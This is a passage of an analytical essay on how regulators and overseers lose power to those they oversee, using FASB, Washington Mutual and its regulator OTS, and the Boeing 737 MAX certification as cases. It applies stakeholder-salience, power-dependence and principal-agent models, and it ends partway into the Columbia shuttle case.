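| Party | 1993 | 1994 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASB | Legitimacy | Legitimacy, which opponents dispute | Legitimacy, urgency and some normative power |
| Companies against the rule | Power and legitimacy | All three | Power and urgency, with less legitimacy after the scandals |
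| Large accounting firms | Power and legitimacy, against the rule | Power and legitimacy, against the rule | Power, with a damaged reputation to rebuild, for the rule |
| Investors for the rule | Legitimacy | Legitimacy | All three |
| Congress | Power and legitimacy | All three, mostly against the rule | All three in the House, but a Senate that won't act |

In 1993 the companies lacked urgency because the rule would not affect their profits for several years. Investors were weak partly because they disagreed with one another. Early that year, some had joined companies in asking only for disclosure.

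The scores fit what happened in 1994, when FASB had one attribute and its opponents had three, but they fit 2004 less well. FASB won in 2004 because powerful people had joined its side, even though the companies opposing it could still win a large majority in the House. The article *FASB rules* lists Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan, the SEC's chairman and the four biggest accounting firms among FASB's supporters. It was also harder to claim that deducting options would ruin companies when 753 of them were already doing it.

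Counting each stakeholder's attributes separately overlooks its allies, though Mitchell and colleagues did note that a stakeholder without power can rely on the power of others. After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Alaskan residents had a legitimate and urgent claim, but they needed the state government and the courts to press it. Anyone scoring an overseer should also score its allies and ask whether they would actually help.

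Such a table is easy to fill in when you know who won. The April 1993 prediction in BioCentury eases this concern somewhat, since it shows that people expected FASB to lose more than a year before the Senate voted. But much else changed between 1994 and 2004. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed in response to the scandals, had begun to fund FASB through compulsory fees on listed companies, which greatly weakened the old threat to its funding. The international accounting board was also working on a similar rule. We can't separate the effects of these changes by comparing only two conflicts.

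They also don't settle whether the retreat was wise. Levitt called his advice "probably the single biggest mistake" of his time at the SEC. Board members came to regret the decision too, although CFO acknowledges that it let FASB "live to fight another day". Nobody knows whether the board would have survived a refusal. It seems clear, though, that the board retreated in a good way. It kept its reasoning intact and made companies publish the figures, so investors had years of data on what options cost by the time the question came up again.

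The opponents also had real arguments. As the Congressional Research Service (2005) summarised them, shareholders rather than the company bear the cost of options, because their shares come to represent a smaller part of the business, and granting an option does not use up any asset. FASB had answers, but few of the speeches against it were about these arguments.

### The fair-value guidance of 2009

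FASB faced Congress again during the financial crisis. Its fair-value rules made banks value many of their investments at market prices. By early 2009 some of these investments had hardly any buyers, prices had collapsed, and the banks were reporting enormous losses. The banks argued that the prices reflected panic and were a poor guide to what the investments would eventually pay.

Thirty-one financial firms and trade groups spent $27.6 million in three months lobbying on this rule and other issues, according to Wall Street Journal figures in ProPublica's *Big Contribs to Congress Paid Off for Banks*. They also directed $286,000 in campaign contributions to members of a key committee. At a House subcommittee hearing on March 12, the chairman explained why he no longer thought Congress should stay out of specific accounting rules (Kanjorski, *Opening Statement of Congressman Paul E. Kanjorski*,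 2009). Robert Herz, then FASB's chairman, gave much the same answer as Beresford had in 1994. He testified that it was not the role of accounting rules to soften economic trouble (IAS Plus, *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market*, 2009).

Three weeks later, on April 2, the board voted to let companies use more of their own judgement in valuing such investments. The Washington Times (2009) said the vote came "under intense pressure from Congress and financial institutions". American Banker's *Congress To Quit Meddling In Accounting Rules* reports that an expert panel later criticised Congress for interfering.

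This defeat was less complete than the one in 1994. The SEC had recommended in January that FASB give more guidance on valuing investments in inactive markets, and the board had already planned to publish some in June. The pressure clearly affected the timing of the guidance, but it is harder to say how much it affected the content.

Even so, the case counts against the idea that legitimacy protects an overseer. Banks were about as unpopular in early 2009 as they have ever been, and taxpayers had just rescued many of them. They had power and an extremely urgent claim but little legitimacy, so counting attributes makes them "dangerous" and only moderately salient. FASB had legitimacy and, by then, secure funding, yet it yielded within three weeks. One explanation is that the banks could borrow legitimacy from elected representatives. Another is that the three attributes do not carry equal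 weight.

Neither episode was isolated. In *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards*, Zeff (2025) discusses 35 cases since the 1940s involving the United States, Britain and the international accounting board. He finds that American critics have increasingly taken their complaints to Congress. Like other public fights, these cases can't show how often overseers lose.

### What the tests found

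The best-known test of the model is *Who matters to CEOs?* (Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld, 1999), a survey by two of the model's creators and a colleague. It compared the attributes that chief executives of 80 large US companies saw in stakeholders with the priority, or salience, they gave those stakeholders. The survey strongly supported the link between attributes and salience but did not find that salience was related to the companies' financial performance.

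This is decent evidence for what the model predicts, but the same executives supplied both sets of ratings. Someone who has just called shareholders powerful and their claims urgent may feel obliged to call them important too. The survey also covered only big companies. *Stakeholder Salience and Corporate Performance* (Burton and Goldsby, 2005) essentially repeated it with managers of small businesses, and only some of the results matched.

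For *A Case Study of Stakeholder Identification and Prioritization by Managers*, Parent and Deephouse (2007) interviewed managers at three levels of seniority on the organising committees of two large sporting events, the Pan American Games and the Games of La Francophonie. Stakeholders with more attributes were again more salient. Power had the largest effect, followed by urgency and then legitimacy, which fits the FASB's experience in 2009. Managers' rank and role also affected which stakeholders seemed important to them.

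Most of the stakeholders in that study were definitive, dominant or dormant, and the other classes were rare. All three common classes include power, so these managers seem to have had few people in mind who lacked it. Two sporting committees are a small sample, and organising a sporting event is not much like running a chemical plant. But if managers elsewhere think the same way, they may leave an overseer who has only legitimacy out of their ranking altogether, rather than place it last.

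None of these studies tested the extension to overseers. They measured how much priority managers said they gave to various groups, and didn't track who won disputes.

### Disputes about the model

*Taking stock of the stakeholder salience tradition* (Khurram, Pestre and Charreire Petit, 2019) reports more than 12,600 citations of the model and reviews 57 articles that tested or developed it. It also sets out three criticisms that Neville, Bell and Whitwell made in 2011, each of which affects how to score an overseer's opponents.

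Neville, Bell and Whitwell argue that urgency affects how much priority a stakeholder gets but does not help to identify stakeholders. On this view, an urgent claim does not make someone a stakeholder if they have no power or legitimacy. Stakeholders can also lack urgency. In April 1993 the technology companies were obviously stakeholders, although the options rule would not affect their profits for years. The argument seems right, and it means that people with no deadline today belong on the list of stakeholders too.

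They argue that the moral legitimacy of a claim matters more than the standing of whoever makes it. The options dispute supports this. Technology companies were respectable businesses in both 1994 and 2004, but after Enron their request to leave the cost of options out of their profits looked much worse. The banks of 2009 are harder to explain this way, unless many people accepted the claim about panic prices while disliking the banks that made it.

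They also object to treating the attributes as either present or absent, since each varies by degree. A yes-or-no table gives the same score to a company that would lose a twentieth of its profits and one that would lose half. Smith and Shaffer report that deducting options would have nearly halved the $2.6 billion profit that Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, made in one year.

The model's creators reviewed it in *Stakeholder Identification and Salience After 20 Years* (Wood, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021). They sorted the contributions of the most influential later papers, compared the issues of 1997 with current ones, and traced the field's development through its main lines of citation. Their review shows how far the idea has spread, but a widely cited model can still predict badly.

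Khurram and colleagues think researchers have neglected the problem that managers can overrate or underrate stakeholders. This matters to overseers because a chief executive who wrongly thinks a regulator is powerless will ignore it, and the regulator may then face a conflict that a clearer warning would have prevented.

It is better to score power, legitimacy and urgency from 0 to 3 than to mark each as present or absent, and to write down the evidence for each score. A threat to leave might score 1 for power if nobody has ever carried one out, and 3 if half the staff already have offers from a competitor. The scores should reflect the view of a named person who has to carry out the decision, and ideally someone should ask that person. It also helps to repeat the scoring for the week before the decision takes effect, because claims that don't seem urgent now may have become urgent by then.

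## Finding out who depends on whom

Emerson (1962) argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* that saying somebody "has power" means very little unless you add over whom, because the same person can dominate one neighbour and obey another. The salience model gives each stakeholder a score for power without specifying over whom. The third check therefore examines what each party in a pair needs from the other and where else it could get it.

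### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson held that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A supplies and falls as it becomes easier for B to get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account the trouble and expense of switching. A builder who badly needs a loan depends heavily on the only lender in town, but much less once a second lender opens. Emerson specified only the direction of these two effects and left the exact formula to experiment.

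Richard Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. A supplier who has never demanded anything can therefore have a lot of power, and an overseer that has never had trouble with its main funder has learned very little about what would happen in a dispute.

Dependence usually runs in both directions without cancelling out, so two parties who badly need each other can each push the other a long way. When one needs the other more, Emerson expected the stronger party to use its advantage, which gives the weaker one a reason to change the relationship. He found four ways to do so. The weaker party can want what the stronger one provides less, find another source for it, make the stronger party value the relationship more, often by giving it status, or cut off the stronger party's alternatives, usually by joining forces with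 others. For instance, a regulator that relies on one company's fees could agree on common rules with neighbouring regulators, so that the company gains nothing by moving.

The weaker party may also leave the imbalance alone and change its own values until giving in stops hurting. Emerson called this cost reduction and thought it explained why some people come to identify with an aggressor. It would also explain how an overseer that keeps conceding in advance can end up captured. Its members give way at first because they have to, and after some years they sincerely think it is good policy.

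### Listing needs and suppliers

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) applied similar reasoning to whole organisations. Organisations need resources that outsiders control, so they tend to yield to those outsiders, whatever their managers would prefer. The book's case studies of Israeli managers and American defence contractors concern the control that governments gain in this way. *More than a Metaphor* (Wry, 2013) calls the theory arguably the most comprehensive of several from about that time on how organisations deal with the world around them.

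According to AcaWiki's summary of *The external control of organizations*, three things determine how dependent an organisation is on whoever controls a resource: how much the resource matters, how few people control it, and how much discretion they have over who gets it. Discretion is easy to overlook. Listed companies fund FASB through compulsory fees, which they cannot withhold when they dislike an accounting rule. Congress has that discretion because it could change the law. So an assessor should look for whoever can stop the money, even if someone else pays it.

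One way to check this is to list what the overseer needs under four headings: money, staff, data and political support. Each entry records who supplies the item, whether they could lawfully or practically withhold it, and how long a replacement would take. Replacement time matters relative to the deadline for a decision, because a regulator that could replace its ten best engineers within a year still depends on them for a decision due this month.

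It also helps to make the same list for the organisation being overseen. An overseer usually wants that organisation to keep doing something useful, so anyone who can cripple the organisation can hurt the overseer too, even if the overseer needs nothing from them directly. A board may have its own lawyers and a secure budget and still be helpless because the staff can walk out.

### An exit threat in numbers

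An exit threat is a threat to leave or withdraw resources, and it is credible when whoever makes it would lose little by leaving. Suppose the board of a research laboratory wants to halt a project that the staff love. The laboratory is worth 100 to the board's mission if the project continues and the staff stay, 120 if the board halts the project and the staff stay, and 10 if the staff leave. For the staff, staying is worth 100 if the project continues and 80 if the board halts it, while leaving is worth 95 because a rival has offered them jobs.

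| Outcome | Worth to the mission | Worth to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| The board gives way and the staff stay | 100 | 100 |
| The board halts the project and the staff stay | 120 | 80 |
| The board halts the project and the staff leave | 10 | 95 |

If the board halts the project, the staff will leave, because staying would be worth 80 to them and leaving is worth 95. Their threat to leave is credible, as it would be against any decision that left them more than 5 worse off. The board expects them to carry it out, so it gives way, which is worth 100 to the board, while halting the project and losing the staff is worth 10.

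If the outside offer falls from 95 to 40, the staff compare 80 with 40 and stay, however angry they are, so the board can halt the project and get its 120. They would leave only if a decision lowered their payoff by more than 60. The board can now act because the staff need the laboratory. Its legal rights are the same as before, and it would still lose just as much if the staff left.

In practice the board will not know how good the offer is. If it halts the project and the staff leave with probability *p*, the expected result for the mission is 120 − 110*p*. That beats the 100 from giving way only if *p* is below about 18 percent. So the board should give way even if it thinks the staff are probably bluffing, and a bluff can work nearly as well as a real offer.

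The example treats the staff as one person, but real employees have to coordinate. Someone who resigns alone may lose a good job and change nothing, and a rival may have room for twenty people but not five hundred. A public job offer to everyone removes much of this difficulty, and such an offer was part of what gave OpenAI's employees so much power when they threatened to leave in 2023. The average outside offer can also be misleading, since an average of 40 may include five people with offers of 95 whom the laboratory cannot run without. Emerson noted that the members a group values most tend to depend on it least, because other groups want them too, and that they will be the first to leave.

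The example also covers only one dispute. If the board gives way, the staff learn that threats work and will probably make more of them. A reputation for firmness may discourage threats, but the board can earn it only by sometimes holding out when yielding would leave it better off in that dispute. The board may be able to avoid this choice by softening its decision. If it could halt the project in a way that lowered the value of staying by 4 instead of 20, staying would be worth 96 to the staff and they would not leave, even for the better offer.

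A safety overseer should examine the figure of 100 most closely. If the project might kill people, a laboratory that continues it could be worth less to the mission than one with no staff, and then the board should let the staff leave. Even a credible threat to leave gives the staff no power over a board that would prefer them gone. But if the rival would hire everyone and run the same project, their departure would protect nobody, and the board has to consider that too.

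### Washington Mutual and its regulator

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was an American agency that regulated thrifts, savings banks that mainly make home loans. It could order a thrift to change its practices, but it depended on thrifts' fees for revenue. The largest thrift was Washington Mutual, a Seattle bank with more than $300 billion in assets. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the bank paid OTS at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue.

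OTS could not easily have replaced that money. Thrifts paid it a total of $267.3 million in 2008, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), and it oversaw about 765 thrifts in 2009. These figures imply that an ordinary thrift paid roughly $300,000, so OTS would have needed about a hundred new ones to make up for losing Washington Mutual.

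The bank could also leave OTS, because American banks can change their regulator by changing their legal form. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes banks choosing whichever form puts them under the least rigorous regulator. Washington Mutual had little reason to leave as long as OTS stayed lenient. A former OTS official who went to work for the bank called OTS's supervision "by far the softest" of any federal bank regulator's. By Emerson's definition, the bank had power over OTS whether or not anyone mentioned leaving.

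In January 2005 the bank's directors approved a plan to make more high-risk home loans, which were also the most profitable. Such loans grew from at least 19 percent of the home loans it made and bought in 2003 to over 47 percent in 2007. OTS did not object to the plan, though its examiners complained year after year about the bank's careless lending. The Senate subcommittee counted over 500 serious deficiencies they had identified from 2004 to 2008.

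The inspectors general give a less dramatic breakdown. Excluding computing and consumer compliance, they counted 545 findings between 2003 and 2008. Of these, 67 were "criticisms", the most severe grade, and 96 were observations, which by definition raised no regulatory concern. Examiners issued only one criticism in 2007, the year the market for risky mortgages collapsed. But the grades were open to pressure. In May 2006 a Washington Mutual official persuaded OTS to reduce a criticism to a recommendation, and a colleague passed on the "good news".

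OTS took no formal action over the bank's lending, though it did issue an order about money laundering controls in October 2007. Until February 2008 it rated the bank 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, meaning "fundamentally sound". It then lowered the rating to 3 and asked the bank's board for a resolution promising improvement, which the bank's own regulatory relations officer drafted. Two OTS managers objected that the draft required no specific corrections, but their regional director approved it. In July the agency's head, John Reich, wrote to the bank's chief executive that a somewhat stronger agreement would follow. He apologised twice for using email, and admitted that outsiders would probably be surprised that no such agreement existed yet. OTS dropped a requirement for an outside review of the board's oversight when the bank asked. It signed the agreement on September 7, eighteen days before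 it closed the bank.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also oversaw Washington Mutual. It repays depositors when a bank fails, and its fund held about $45 billion. The FDIC therefore stood to lose a great deal from the bank collapsing, and OTS from the bank leaving its supervision. In the summer of 2008 the FDIC pressed for a rating of 4 and $5 billion in new capital, and OTS resisted both. When the FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, told the bank about the disagreement over its rating, Reich wrote to his deputy, "I cannot believe the continuing audacity of this woman."

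The FDIC had legal powers but found them hard to use. Under an agreement between the agencies, it had to show that a bank was very risky before its examiners could inspect the files, but it needed the files to show this. It could have taken enforcement action without OTS but decided against it because of the procedural steps involved. OTS agreed to the rating of 4 on September 18. A week later OTS closed the bank, and the FDIC immediately sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. It was the largest bank failure in American history, though the sale spared the insurance fund any loss.

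Emerson's rule would predict this difference between the two agencies, but the comparison is rough. Even the FDIC did not challenge the bank's rating until 2008, when the losses were already obvious.

### Was it capture?

The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011) summarised the Senate's findings as a case of regulatory capture. Whether that description is right depends on how one defines capture and how much proof one requires.

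The best-known theory is that of the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, typically by keeping out competitors. One of his examples was state licensing of occupations. Stigler also thought that researchers should infer a law's real purpose from who gained by it. But, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them and can then accuse them of having arranged it.

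Washington Mutual does not fit Stigler's version well, because it wanted weaker enforcement rather than a barrier against competitors. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and they review several ways it might happen. Officials may hope for favours, or they may want to serve the public but fear retaliation. They may also deal with an industry for so long that they start to think like the people in it. James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and it closely resembles Emerson's cost reduction.

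Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone, since it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only what Olney expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss want anyone who claims capture to give an account of the public interest that critics could in principle refute, and to show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's. They also want proof that the industry intended this shift and acted on that intention effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

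The first two requirements are fairly easy to meet here. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests using the statute as a guide to the public interest. OTS had a duty to keep thrifts safe and sound. Its policy generally called for formal action against an institution that had broken earlier promises to correct its faults, and the inspectors general concluded that OTS should have followed that policy.

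The third is harder. There is good evidence that the bank sought lenient treatment and got it on particular points, such as the downgraded criticism and the missing review of its board. Its chief executive also pressed OTS by email in June 2008 to delay the agreement. But most of the damage came from the years before 2008, when, according to the Senate subcommittee, OTS officials never discussed enforcement among themselves. Lobbying over the wording of a memo does not explain that silence. The fees gave OTS a motive for it, but Carpenter and Moss are right that a motive is not proof. The subcommittee wrote only that conflicts of interest "may have also tempered" the agency's willingness to act. It put more weight on a culture of deference, in which Reich called the bank "my largest constituent".

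The main rival explanation is that the examiners misjudged the risk. They told the inspectors general that they had not lowered the rating for the quality of the bank's loans because the bank was making money and borrowers were paying. In 2006 the examiner in charge wrote that the faults he had found were not serious enough to outweigh everything the bank was doing right. OTS also increased its examination time from about 18,000 hours in 2003 to more than 31,000 in 2007, which an agency trying to overlook problems would be unlikely to do. The FDIC, which had less reason to please the bank, accepted the same rating of 2 through 2006.

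Reich went further and blamed a run by depositors instead of any regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors did withdraw nearly $17 billion in the eight days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The inspectors general admit that nobody can know whether earlier enforcement would have saved Washington Mutual, but that doesn't explain why there was none.

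Misjudgement cannot be the whole answer, because the examiners had seen the danger. In their 2005 report, they warned that the favourable market might be "masking potentially higher credit risk", and under the agency's guidance, profitable loans were not sufficient evidence of safety. James Vanasek, the bank's chief risk officer at the time, thought the examiners had done an excellent job of raising the issues and could not explain why their superiors were not tougher.

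The most telling evidence is that OTS was stricter with other thrifts. Reich wrote in his email that OTS "almost always" imposed an agreement on thrifts with a rating of 3, yet Washington Mutual went six months without one. OTS kept its own records of whether other thrifts had corrected their faults, but at Washington Mutual it relied on the bank's records. If OTS had been lenient because it was optimistic about mortgages in general, it would have been lenient with all thrifts. Its leniency towards the largest one looks much more like dependence, although the bank's size and complexity also made it harder to supervise, as the examiners often said.

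Dependence and misjudgement may have worked together. An overseer can more easily believe that a bank is basically sound when the bank pays an eighth of its budget, and the belief then feels like a professional judgement. This one case can't show how much each contributed. Anyone assessing an overseer can make the same comparison well before anything fails, by taking the organisation it depends on most, finding a few smaller ones with similar faults, and checking whether the overseer has dealt with them in the same way.

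## Checking whether the overseer has its own evidence and enough time

Washington Mutual's regulator relied on the bank's own records to judge whether the bank had corrected its faults. An overseer in that position may have all the legal power it needs and still approve whatever it receives, because it has no good grounds to refuse. The fourth check covers where the overseer's evidence comes from and how long the overseer has to use it.

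### How an uninformed principal loses control

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents an economic model of this problem. In the model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent works for her. They could be a board and its managers, or a thesis adviser and a student.

1. There are several possible projects, which all look alike at first. Some would be very bad for the principal or the agent, so neither wants to pick one at random. Doing nothing is worth zero to both.
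2. Both investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. Otherwise they learn nothing. Each can raise the probability by working harder, at a growing cost.
3. If the principal has learned the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent wants.
4. If only the agent has learned them, he proposes his own favourite. She approves it as long as their interests are close enough that she expects it to be better than nothing.
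5. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens.

The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the principal is busy and learns the facts only 20 percent of the time (*E* = 0.2), while the agent learns them 90 percent of the time (*e* = 0.9). The agent then decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of cases, even though the principal could overrule him every time. The principal decides in 20 percent, and nothing happens in the remaining 8 percent.

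She has good reason to approve his proposals when she is uninformed. Say her best project is worth 100 to her and his favourite is worth 50 to her on average. Approving what he proposes gives her 0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 50 = 56, before the cost of investigating. If she refused whenever she was uninformed, she would get only 20.

If the principal investigated more, she would overrule the agent more often, which would give him less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, such as checking for embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong. More monitoring of that kind makes people behave better. Safety overseers do both jobs. Checking that a factory has fitted the right bolts is monitoring, while judging a new design is much closer to the situation in their model.

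The agent may also hold information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. In the basic model, he shares it only if her favourite project would give him more than a fraction *e* of what his own would. If *e* is 0.9, that means more than 90 percent. So a well-informed company that expects to lose a lot under the regulator's preferred design has a good reason to withhold what it knows, even if it never lies.

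### Refusing by default

An overseer usually approves or refuses a proposal instead of choosing among projects, and some proposals could kill people. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions with the same probabilities as before, and one in ten of the agent's proposals would do serious harm. The overseer makes 200 of the decisions with full information, and these are the same whatever it does when uninformed. If it always approves when uninformed, it lets through 720 proposals, 72 of them harmful. If it always refuses, it stops all 720, including the 648 harmless ones.

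Refusing is better only when a harmful project does more than 9 times as much harm as a harmless one does good, because harmless projects outnumber harmful ones 648 to 72. A harmful aircraft design surely exceeds that threshold, but a harmful office layout probably doesn't.

Refusing by default looks much better if the agent can prove that a proposal is safe. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility in a footnote. When some projects would hurt the principal and the agent has evidence that the principal can verify, the principal can withhold approval until the agent rules out the harmful ones. Suppose agents can do this for three quarters of the harmless proposals. Then 486 harmless projects go ahead and 162 are lost, while the overseer still stops all 72 harmful ones. Refusing by default is now the better policy if a harmful project does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a harmless one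 does good. Without such proof, the threshold is 9 times.

The loss can be larger than this calculation shows. An agent who expects a refusal may stop looking for good projects, and some safe proposals are very hard to prove safe. People waiting for a delayed product will also blame the overseer, which gives them a reason to use whatever informal power they have.

Credibility is also a problem, because an overseer that expects most proposals to be fine will be tempted to approve them, whatever it has announced. A law can help by keeping a product off the market until the overseer approves it, as with new drugs, but it can't stop a tired official from signing an approval without reading the proposal.

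### What shifts control to the agent

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give the agent more real authority while the principal keeps the formal right to decide.

- Overload: a principal with many agents has less time to investigate each one.
- Urgency: the less time there is before a project loses its value, the more cursory her investigation will be.
- Lenient rules and reputation: a principal may want to be known for stepping in only on important matters, so that agents keep working hard.
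- Performance pay: an agent whose pay depends on results investigates more, and the principal sees less need to check.
- Several principals: each may leave the investigating to the others, or the agent may play them off against one another.

A firm may sensibly choose to overload its managers so that they cannot interfere. A safety overseer with too few inspectors also ends up hands-off, but usually not by choice.

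Urgency is the easiest constraint on oversight for an agent to exploit. An agent whose project would not suit the principal might submit it late, so that she has less time to discover the problem. Aghion and Tirole add that she may learn to treat lateness as a warning and investigate more closely. They also point out that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

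The model's principal always knows whether she has learned the facts, so the model leaves out the danger that a real overseer may believe it understands a design when it doesn't know about the most important part.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, so the legal default is refusal. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service, killing 346 people.

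The fullest account of what went wrong is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its conclusions therefore deserve some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and test records.

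The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS took its readings from a single external sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down again and again while the pilots fought it.

The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees called authorized representatives, who act for the agency while working for the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several important pieces of information never reached the FAA.

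In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

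In June 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. According to the meeting minutes, calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the plan.

In March 2016 Boeing approved a change that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the change until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

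Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the discount could have come to almost $400 million. In the model, a company shares little information when the regulator's preferred outcome would give it far less than the company's own preferred outcome, and Boeing may have been in that position.

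Boeing's own managers, like the FAA, gave approval without key information. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test pilot had found it catastrophic. He said he had relied on his engineers.

Boeing's silence about the simulator result broke no rule, because the company had no duty to report it. The committee thought this was a strong argument for creating such a duty. Refusing by default could not have helped much, because the FAA did not know what it was missing. It would have been more useful to require applicants to report every change to a safety-related system after the first review, and every test that contradicts an assumption in the application.

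### When the regulator has the evidence and ignores it

In some of the FAA's failures, the agency had relevant facts, but its managers decided that other things mattered more. Managers overruled FAA specialists who objected to Boeing's lightning protection for the 787. The committee reports that several career officials had documented cases of managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own experts. The FAA also let Boeing leave a modern crew alerting system out of the MAX after the company argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive.

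Managers may have good reasons to overrule a specialist, who sees one risk and not the whole aircraft. But staff who expect to be overruled will stop raising concerns. In a draft FAA survey from February 2020, 49 percent of the employees who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as one reason people don't report them. Forty-three percent thought the FAA delegated too much to industry.

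The delegated staff felt pressure too. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorized representatives, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA survey came after the crashes, which may have made its answers more negative, but Boeing conducted its survey before the crashes, at the height of the MAX's certification.

### The two crashes and the grounding

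Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than twenty times. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

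That estimate is less damning than it sounds because it covered the whole life of the fleet. If the aircraft flew for thirty years, it would mean a crash every two years on average, with fewer at first while the fleet was small. Officials could have thought that a fix within months would be soon enough. It is harder to excuse Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, who told committee staff a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

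The FAA began its own detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, almost two years after certifying the aircraft. According to the transport department's inspector general, this was the first time the agency had a complete picture of how the system worked. A draft dated February 8 found that Boeing had complied with the rules. On March 10 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another sensor failure, killing all 157 people on board.

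China grounded the MAX first, the European Union and Canada followed, and the FAA grounded it on March 13. The FAA had earlier said it lacked the data to ground the aircraft. The foreign regulators probably knew less about MCAS than the FAA, but they were more willing to ground the aircraft until someone could explain the crashes.

Certification shifts the burden of proof. Before the FAA certified the MAX in 2017, Boeing had to show, at least formally, that the plane was safe. Afterwards, the FAA wanted evidence that it was unsafe. Some shift is reasonable, since grounding a fleet on every suspicion would strand passengers and might lead some of them to drive, which is more dangerous. But two similar crashes of a new model within five months should be enough to put the burden back on the manufacturer.

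### Delegation since 2019

The FAA took back part of the work it had delegated to Boeing when it stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate when it leaves the factory, and they are separate from approval of the design. Boeing kept its wider authority to do certification work, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

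From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft on alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). The FAA's findings were comparable to Boeing's, and from July 20, 2026, Boeing could again issue certificates for all its MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA, 2026). The FAA had also been relaxing the production limits it imposed after a panel flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the limit rose from 38 to 47 aircraft a month over the past year.

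Issuing certificates in alternating weeks gave the FAA its own evidence to compare with Boeing's, which is much better than trusting the company's record. The test was still imperfect, because Boeing's staff knew that the agency was comparing their work with its own, and they may be less careful now that the comparison has ended. The FAA says it will continue its inspections and audits. It could also keep issuing a randomly chosen tenth of the certificates itself, to continue the comparison on a smaller scale.

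Even a perfect check of each aircraft before delivery would not have prevented the two crashes, because MCAS was part of the approved design, but it might have caught a different fault. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 MAX aircraft without a working alert to warn pilots when the two outside sensors disagreed. Boeing had known about this for more than a year, and an authorized representative had agreed to postpone the repair until 2020.

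The FAA also seems to have become more closely involved in design. It certified a smaller version, the MAX-7, on August 3, 2026, after almost a decade, and has also certified the 737-10, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA certifies B737-10*. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors, the areas in which it had misunderstood MCAS. It also required changes to the flight-control software and the crew alerting system. This is the FAA's own account, and outsiders will find it hard to tell how deep the reviews went.

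### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

A decision-maker can also stay uninformed by declining to look. During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off and struck the left wing. NASA engineers saw the strike on film but could not tell how much damage it had done.

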